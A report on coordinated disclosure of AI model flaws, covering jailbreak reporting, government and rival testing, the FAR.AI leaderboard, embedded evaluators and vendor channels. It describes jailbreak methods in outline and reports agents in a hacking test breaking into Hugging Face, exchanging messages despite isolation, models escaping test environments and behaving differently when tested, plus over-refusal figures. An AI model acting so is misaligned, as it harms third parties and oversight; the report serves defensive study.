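# How researchers, AI developers and academics share findings on model vulnerabilities, and what one organisation cannot do alone

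## Model flaws and the practice of coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means privately telling a product's makers about a flaw and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay. The practice developed in software security from 1988 onwards. Researchers, companies and governments are now trying to apply it to large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it.

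Developers use safeguards to prevent misuse of these models. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes a description of them that includes changes to the model, such as refusal training and unlearning (attempts to remove dangerous knowledge), and external tools, such as classifiers that screen text. None of these safeguards is foolproof, and outsiders keep finding ways past them. The person who finds a gap can rarely close it, and several companies' models may share it, so a finding does little good until it reaches people who can act on it.

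### Terms

The broadest term is *flaw*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve bad intent or have hurt anyone yet. An event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy is an *incident*.

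Suppose a shop puts next week's discount code in its chat assistant's instructions and tells the assistant to withhold it until Monday. If the assistant sometimes prints the code when asked about opening hours, it has a flaw. If a customer can extract the code on purpose, the flaw is also a *vulnerability*. If the assistant refuses a plain request for the code but reveals it when the customer asks for a poem whose lines begin with the code's characters, the poem request is a *jailbreak*.

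If the poem trick also gets the assistant to reveal the supplier's prices, the staff rota and whatever else the shop wants to keep back, it is the shop's equivalent of a *universal jailbreak*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave use that term in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) for jailbreaks that consistently get through safeguards across a wide variety of harmful requests. If the trick also works on a rival shop's assistant that runs on another developer's model, the flaw is *transferable*. A universal jailbreak may not be transferable, since it can work on every forbidden subject in one model and fail on all others. Longpre and colleagues use "universal flaws" differently, to mean flaws that can affect many systems at once.

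Many recent models also produce intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Developers often hide it from users. The shop assistant might write "the code is SPRING10, which I may not give out before Monday" in its trace, then politely refuse to share the code in its answer. A customer who sees the trace still learns the code. Flaws in how a model reasons, or in how a developer handles the trace, have no settled name; *reasoning-level flaw* is a working label for them.

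### How software security reached coordinated disclosure

Within hours of its release on 2 November 1988, the Morris worm, a self-copying program, had infected an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to a history in Communications of the ACM, a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. People at MIT, Utah and Berkeley each analysed the worm and understood parts of it, while two computer scientists at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, checked the fixes and distributed them.

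Less than two weeks later, the Computer Emergency Response Team was founded at Carnegie Mellon University. Its coordination centre, CERT/CC, has handled software vulnerabilities ever since. DARPA (1988) argued in its announcement that computer systems and their weaknesses were so varied that "no single organization can be expected to maintain an in-house expertise" to respond alone. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists, told Communications of the ACM that the founders also wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public.

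That discretion soon drew complaints. CERT privately told vendors about a security hole and later published a short notice saying where to get the patch. On Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993 for open discussion of security holes, Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, objected that the notices often left him wondering what the bug was. He agreed with another subscriber that because many systems descended from the same old code, people whose vendor was not on CERT's list could not tell whether they were at risk. Vixie (1994), in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, defended CERT, arguing that it does a good service if vendors hear of a bug before everybody else does. But his account also showed the limits of secrecy. Attackers were generally already using the hole when CERT heard of it, some vendors ignored the warning, and the remaining attackers learned of the hole from the public notice.

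Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between these positions. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes it from full disclosure, which makes the details public without waiting for the vendor, and from so-called responsible disclosure, in which the reporter sets a timetable and expects the vendor to adapt. Under coordinated disclosure, the reporter and the vendor negotiate a publication date, sometimes through a third party called a *coordinator*, and keep the details private until then. This period is called the *embargo*. CERT/CC typically plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, or on another date that it negotiates with the reporter. Because the 45 days are counted from that first attempt, a vendor cannot extend them by failing to answer.

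Some vendors also run a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. The payment gives a finder a reason to report a flaw rather than sell it.

### One software flaw, from report to advisory

curl is a free program for transferring data over networks, with more than twenty billion installations. As curl's *CVE-2023-38545* (2023) records, Jay Satiro reported a flaw in it on 30 September 2023. curl can send its traffic through an intermediary server, a SOCKS5 proxy, and can leave it to the proxy to look up the address of a website. The proxy accepts names of up to 255 bytes. For a longer name curl was supposed to do the lookup itself, but if the proxy responded slowly, a variable reverted to its old value and curl copied the whole name into a block of memory that could be too small for it. The surplus then overwrote whatever lay next to it. A malicious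 website could set this off by redirecting curl to an address with an enormous name.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, introduced the bug himself. In *How I made a heap overflow in curl*, Stenberg (2023) traces it to a change he made in February 2020 and says nobody noticed it for 1,315 days. A small fix makes curl return an error when the name is too long, and a dedicated test checks that it does.

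Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, sets out the usual route from there:

1. The report stays private while the security team tries to reproduce the problem and agrees a severity with the reporter.
2. The team writes a patch and an advisory, which gives the affected versions and the exact change that introduced the flaw. It assigns a number from CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
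3. About a week before release, the team alerts the distributors of open-source operating systems, so that they can prepare their own updates.
4. On release day the team ships the repaired version and publishes the advisory and the original report. The finder can then claim a bounty.

The repair is visible before release day. For a flaw of low or medium severity, the team posts it in curl's public code repository without mentioning security. If the flaw is serious, the team holds the repair back until about 48 hours before release, so that others have less time to spot it. In Satiro's case, the team contacted the distributors on 3 October and published the new version and the advisory together on 11 October. He received 4,660 US dollars.

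The case followed the usual procedure but was unusually serious. The team rated it high, a level that only two of its roughly eighty confirmed vulnerabilities had reached or passed in about five years. curl now pays no bounties and asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, a pause that Stenberg announced in a blog post titled *curl summer of bliss*.

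### The same steps for a language model

Suppose the shop's customer now reports the poem trick to the model's developer. The developer has to reproduce it, and this step already differs from the curl case. With a long enough name, a small enough block of memory and a slow enough proxy, curl overflows every time. A language model normally picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and the code on the next. A useful report therefore gives the success rate over a stated number of attempts, along with the model's version and settings. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, written by the organisers of a reporting trial at the hacker conference DEF CON 32, describes models as "statistical beasts". The organisers paid bounties for reports that showed a model departing from its published description and supported the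 finding with a good dataset of test runs.

An attack with a low success rate is still a risk because it can be repeated. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works one time in twenty has about a 92% chance of working at least once in fifty attempts. The same arithmetic makes a fix hard to confirm. If a hundred attempts in a row fail after the fix, the true success rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

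The next step is to find the cause. Stenberg could point to the faulty lines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, so their vulnerabilities are harder to pin down than those in ordinary software, even when they are easy to exploit. In *Mind the Gap*, a position paper with figures from June 2025, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues list poor or polluted training data, reused model weights and the surrounding code as possible origins, and think that it may be impossible to prove the exact cause. Outsiders can seldom help with the search, because developers usually keep their models confidential. Bieringer and colleagues suggest demonstrating the underlying mechanism on a public model, so that other developers can check their own. They concede that this works only if the mechanism has been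 identified correctly.

A software patch replaces faulty code with correct code. The developer of a model more often retrains it on examples of the attack or adds a filter, and either fix can miss variants of the attack. Suppose a user gets a model to produce prohibited text by asking for a poem whose lines' first letters spell it out. A filter that looks for the exact wording of that request will miss a request for a song, or for a list of towns with the right initials. Blocking every poem whose first letters spell something would catch more attacks, but would also block harmless birthday verses. The developer has to track both missed attacks and blocked harmless requests, because lowering one rate tends to raise the other.

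Researchers disagree about how far such repairs can go. Bieringer and colleagues note that researchers often know dozens or hundreds of methods for constructing a malicious input, that defences for large models are hard to evaluate, and that some reported weaknesses may have no fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful. They say that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, and that some techniques block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both can be right if a fix means blocking the reported method and close variants of it. Safeguards repaired this way may still fail against new methods, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves say that researchers consistently find them.

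A company that runs a model on its own servers has one advantage over curl's developers, because it can put a filter in place for all its users at once, whereas someone has to install each new version of curl. Developers of open-weight models lack this advantage, since anyone may download and modify the files. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, points out that disclosure for such models now has to account for altered copies that no one controls.

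Publication comes next. The curl advisory could describe the bug in full because the repaired version came out with it. A jailbreak is often just text that any reader can paste into a chat window. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that if a researcher posts a powerful one on social media, malicious users can extract dangerous information before the developer fixes the flaw. If the fix is only partial, some of that danger remains after the embargo ends, and if the flaw is transferable, the post also exposes every other developer whose model has it. Bieringer and colleagues consider it an open question how responsible disclosure should work under these conditions. They propose that organisations collect malicious inputs and share them in batches, so that developers have time to adapt. But if the method is withheld, people with a similar system cannot tell whether they are at risk, a problem Bugtraq's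 subscribers complained of in 1994.

### Whether a jailbreak is a security flaw

Security engineers traditionally ask whether an attack damages a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that gives a stranger dangerous instructions may leak no customer files and keep running normally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have, and concentrate on matters like data theft and access to other people's accounts. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", for which it thinks a disclosure programme is the wrong tool.

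The traditional categories can cover more than this suggests. Bieringer and colleagues class tampering with an input to change a model's output as an attack on integrity, and a jailbreak fits that description. British officials also favour treating safeguard bypasses like software vulnerabilities. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discussed this in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they thought bounty programmes for bypassing safeguards could help in the way that vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software.

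The answer determines where the finder should send a report, if the vendor has a channel for one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found no disclosure channel at 36% of 264 vendors. The answer also affects *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave caution that such promises may not clearly cover jailbreaks when the standard security channels exclude them.

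### The parties and what they want

HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the roles in a software case as finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator. Satiro found the curl bug, reported it and wrote the patch. An outsider who breaks a confidential model cannot patch it, so they depend on the developer to decide whether and when to act.

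Independent researchers want a simple way to report flaws, credit for finding them, freedom to discuss their work afterwards and, often, payment. They also want legal protection, since probing a model for harmful output breaches developers' usage policies. Academics want most of the same things but have a stronger need to publish, because the method itself is their result. SC Media's *The politics of vulnerabilities* reported on an earlier round of this dispute, over software, in which researchers claimed that public discussion of flaws advances software engineering as a science, while vendors wanted to keep the details from people who would exploit them.

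Developers want enough detail to reproduce the problem and enough time to deal with it. When Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in 2025, people who report flaws asked for short forms, while those who receive the reports asked for comprehensive ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest less admirable motives. They argue that a company that advertises how well its models resist outside testers has reason to play down a successful attack, and that a written record of a risk might later help someone suing the company. Both write as outside testers with their own frustrations, and they give more evidence that these incentives exist than that companies act on them.

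Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that does *red-teaming* for several developers, which means it tests their models before release by attacking them with permission. Red-teamers want developers to fix the flaws they find. In Gleave's experience, developers listen but dispute how severe the flaws are and set the timetable themselves.

Government institutes want to know how easily a model's safeguards fail and what the model could then help someone do. *Policy Pulse* summarises an AISI test in which a universal jailbreak got a model to produce forbidden cyber content on every query tried. The newsletter calls such findings "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

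Coordinators such as CERT/CC, which has begun to accept AI cases, want every affected developer to hear of a flaw before the public does. They told Longpre and colleagues that they therefore need to know whether the person reporting a flaw has already published it or is about to. Of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only CERT's and Google's asked for this information.

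## What outside and joint testing finds that a developer's own testing misses

A developer can test its own model for months before release, with full access to how it works. It also picks the testers and decides which results to publish. Outsiders may think of attacks the developer's staff did not try, and anyone who runs the same attacks on several companies' models can compare them. But outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to see more than a paying customer can. NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), called this a "lopsided power dynamic". Government institutes, rival developers, contest organisers and independent non-profits have different arrangements for what they may see and publish.

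### Government institutes

AISI has been building a testing team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. In November 2024 the two institutes published their first joint pre-release test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that jailbreaks got the model to give answers "that should have been prevented", and that the American institute thought this was consistent with earlier research on such systems.

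In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers had judged the software bugs separately from weaknesses in the model, and at first believed that other protections made them useless to an attacker. CAISI combined the bugs with an attack on the model itself and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have used this method to control the computer that the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

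AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave its testers non-public details of those safeguards, including the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and received more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its system, from unprotected to fully protected, along with its classifiers' scores for each exchange. Testers can use these scores to judge how close a failed attack came to succeeding, which an ordinary customer can't tell from a refusal. The institutes found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's usual detection missed, and Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

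These accounts come from the companies, which chose when to publish them and wrote mostly about flaws they had already repaired. AISI staff also publish their own findings. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that AISI had broken the safeguards of every frontier system it tested. This took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and Davies credits the gains to engineering investment. His team has worked with most of the frontier developers, so it could make a comparison that none of them could make from its own tests.

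### Rival developers

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Each company ran its in-house tests through the other's API, the interface programmers use to access a model. Each also relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the tests would measure how the models themselves had learned to behave. They published separate reports on 27 August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse far more readily than it had expected, giving detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and plans for terrorist attacks with little or no resistance. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but resisted jailbreaks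 less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also declined up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts.

A competitor has a commercial interest in finding fault, so the results that favoured the other company are more persuasive. The failures are harder to interpret because some filters were relaxed for the test, so a harmful answer did not prove that a customer could have got the same answer from the finished product. The exercise also came late, as the models were already on sale when testing began and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared.

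Such an exchange also depends on goodwill between competitors. At the start of August, before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

### Public contests

The largest early contest took place at DEF CON in August 2023, where 2,244 people attacked eight companies' models and produced more than 17,000 conversations. They worked on the organisers' laptops for 50 minutes at a time and did not know whose model they were attacking. The organisers published their analysis the following year, when it was more useful for planning further contests than for repairing the models.

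In 2024 the organisers chose a single open model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. The trial drew 495 participants and paid for well-evidenced reports that the model did not match its published description. A panel from the institute judged the submissions and decided what to change in the model's documentation. This gave participants someone to report to, which the 2023 contest had largely lacked.

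Contests have since grown and moved online. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran with AISI in the spring of 2025. It tested 22 AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email or moving files. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, about one in thirty, got an agent to break its rules. Successful attacks often worked on other models too, so a developer that looked only at its own results would not have learned how many competitors' models shared the same flaws.

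In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of its classifiers to public testing. Private testers had already spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. In the public trial, 339 people attacked the newer version for about a week, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The newer version was an easier target, though, because Anthropic had loosened it after the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The trial showed that the more usable version could be broken, but not whether the public would have broken the prototype too.

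### Two results that are hard to compare

In January 2026 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic described the next generation of these classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic reported that red-teaming found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. In April AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These results concern different systems and do not show that outsiders find in hours what a developer's own programme misses in a year.

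Anthropic's total adds up the hours of everyone who tried, whereas AISI's figure is the time that expert testers took to succeed. If successes arrive at a steady rate per hour of work, 1,700 hours without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to one success in about 570 hours. A more skilled team could have a much higher rate against the same system.

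The tests also had different targets. Anthropic's classifiers were built mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 concerned cyberattacks. Defenders need much of the same information about computer security as attackers, so a developer can't simply block the subject. In Davies's figures, the subject alone changed the time needed by a factor of thirty. AISI also broke an OpenAI model, so its result isn't direct evidence of what Anthropic's testers overlooked.

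In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at AISI published an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, though not necessarily against the version described in January. This is better evidence that outsiders can find what a developer's own programme has not. It does not show how often they do, because nobody has given both groups the same system, subject and number of hours.

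### One set of attacks on four developers

FAR.AI has come closest to a like-for-like comparison, though it compared developers with one another rather than insiders with outsiders. In July 2026 it ran one set of attacks on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI through their ordinary APIs, and published a ranking under its own name. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers sent the companies an unredacted version before publication so that the companies could correct errors and fix their models, and left operational details out of the public version.

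The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks. It used software to assemble 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. The team then tested whether each attack could extract help with chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive or cyber threats. For these tests it wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five domains.

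Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team narrowed the field in stages:

1. Each attack faced eight requests in each domain and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least three-quarters counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

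The results split the four developers into two pairs.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
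| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost of a successful attack depends mainly on how many attacks someone must try before one works. About one random attack in 16 succeeded on Grok 4.5 and one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI also corrected for attacks that largely duplicated each other. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its summary of the work, FAR.AI put the cost for Grok in the cyber domain alone at $24. The cost estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than as actual prices.

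For the two models in which testing found no universal jailbreak, $14,000 is a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. Testing also found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it did in SpaceXAI's previous model, Grok 4.3. Grok 4.3's successor no longer had the ten universal jailbreaks that expert-built attacks had found in biology, but it did no better in the other four domains. FAR.AI notes that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one. With that comparison, SpaceXAI could have reported real progress in biology without showing that it remained far behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

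#### How far the comparison holds

Test conditions differed somewhat between the four models, although FAR.AI's summary calls them identical. The team tested Gemini two weeks before the others and limited it to much shorter answers. It first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, but ran Grok and Gemini at a high one. These differences probably don't explain the gap in results. The shorter limit may have cut off fewer than one answer in a thousand. Timm and colleagues also say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have disadvantaged the two winners, Claude and GPT.

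The automated grading probably undercounted successes. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts. If the misses fell evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the bar. The hand-labelled sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and three older models, so the error rates for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 are unknown, though it would take a very large error to turn several hundred successes into none.

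Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that nobody should read the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point, since FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would have helped a real attacker. The 231 successful attacks are also not all separate flaws, because many reuse the same techniques, and the expert-built attacks mostly worked better on weaknesses that random search had already exposed. But Shah's objection does not explain why the same attacks on the same requests failed against Claude and GPT.

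The good results need just as much caution, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. These are expensive to run but can work well against the best-defended models. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, but FAR.AI found none when it tested the same model about two months later. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in between, or AISI's experts may have used an attack that FAR.AI's set did not contain. Either way, a clean result in FAR.AI's tests shows only that a model resists common attacks.

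That still matters because it means common attacks can be stopped. Timm and colleagues think the strong results came from more than a year of work on several independent layers of defence, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The techniques are public, and other developers could adopt them. FAR.AI also says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its 2025 findings, including those from red-teaming GPT-5, led OpenAI and Google to make fixes.

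### Displacement

Someone whose request is refused by one model can take it to another with weaker safeguards. Criminologists call the equivalent for burglary or theft *displacement*: better locks on one street can move burglars to the next. For someone who can use any of the four models in FAR.AI's test, a universal jailbreak costs $58, the lowest figure among the four. That cost would stay the same even if Anthropic made Claude ten times harder to break.

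*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the attacker's search as a race between finding a weak model and giving up or being noticed by a company's security staff. Strong safeguards still help in this account, because each refusal slows the attacker and creates a chance of being caught. They also protect any capabilities that only a well-defended model has. An attacker gains little by switching to a model that lacks the necessary knowledge, and FAR.AI did not measure how much knowledge its target models had.

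There is less evidence that attackers switch systems after a refusal. A Cambridge study of how Boko Haram uses AI, cited by Timm and colleagues, found evidence that members had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks. They plainly had several systems to choose from, but this does not establish that a refusal from one sent them to another. FAR.AI's own researchers provide a clearer, harmless example. They used open-weight models to rate how dangerous their test requests were because proprietary models often refused.

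Their workaround also shows the limits of fixing only the four models on the leaderboard. A developer can close the gaps in its own model, but it cannot control where users go after the model refuses them. Even if Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI matched their rivals, an attacker could still download an open-weight model and run it without any outside filter. Davies reported in 2025 that such models were about fifteen times easier to compromise than closed ones.

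### Investigation after an incident

Outsiders can also investigate after something has gone wrong. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, investigated the incident. They and OpenAI published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test would be scored, rather than to steal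 the answers.

An outsider who could only question the finished model could not have read those messages. METR proposes to conduct investigations of this kind by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and examining the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR has since begun to investigate separate incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The developer has to agree to such an inquiry, which starts only after the harm has occurred.

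### Embedded evaluators

A model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argued in May that evaluators therefore need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It warned that without this access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to check developers' claims about loss of control.

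On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord and committed to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide pointed to an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

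METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be financially independent of it and hold none of its shares. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

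Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

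No other evaluator at Anthropic has as much access as METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says an evaluator should be free to publish its observations without prior restriction, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio's arrangement does not meet that standard, although Anthropic says it will consider extending SecureBio's rights after the review.

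Two METR reports from 5 November came from an arrangement that began before the pledge, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The reports concern how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, rather than jailbreaks, but they show what close access can add. After seeing a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other internal data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about a warning threshold, saying in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those models had plausibly crossed it already.

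Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that the details could help other developers go faster. Under this earlier arrangement, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. The narrower rules for embedded evaluators should let them publish more of the evidence, if Anthropic follows those rules.

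#### OpenAI

OpenAI took longer, and while it was still negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If that is true, evaluators who rely on interviews with staff will learn less.

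On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each evaluator receives what its assessment needs, which may include unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

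Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

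Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms give them less access than Altman promised in September. On the terms he quotes, he is right, because OpenAI decides what each assessment needs, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic get roughly an employee's access, except for the excluded categories. He hopes OpenAI will treat the pilot as a step towards the fuller commitment.

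## Reporting a flaw to one developer

Evaluators inside a company can talk directly to the people who maintain its safeguards. People outside it have to look for a form or an e-mail address, check whether the company wants reports of that kind, and accept its terms. The company then decides how serious the flaw is and whether to fix it. In some programmes it also decides whether the finder may ever discuss the flaw.

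### Finding a channel

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine categories of AI product. For each vendor, they checked bug bounty platforms, search results, its website and a database of security.txt files, in which websites list their security contacts.

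Of the vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws, and another 21 offered little more than a contact address. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports under a published policy but didn't pay for them. Companies that develop models did much better than the rest, with only 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms. The researchers may have missed some channels, but they note that anyone reporting a flaw would probably struggle to find those too.

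Sometimes the finder doesn't know which company to tell. The customer who tricks a shop's AI assistant with a poem deals only with the shop, which may not disclose whose model it uses. If the weakness is in the model, the shop can't fix it. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies in the shop's position forward such reports to the model's developer, or name the developer and point researchers to its policy.

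A company can also have more than one channel for the same problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives one e-mail address for jailbreaks, and its bug bounty policy, published in May 2026, gives another. SpaceXAI asks for jailbreak reports to be e-mailed to its safety team, according to a security.txt file that is under its former name, xAI, and has an expiry date of 7 June 2026.

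### Checking the scope

A company can have a channel for reporting flaws without wanting reports about its models. Only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues went through those policies and counted how often vendors accepted or excluded each type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
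| Prompt injection (planting text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

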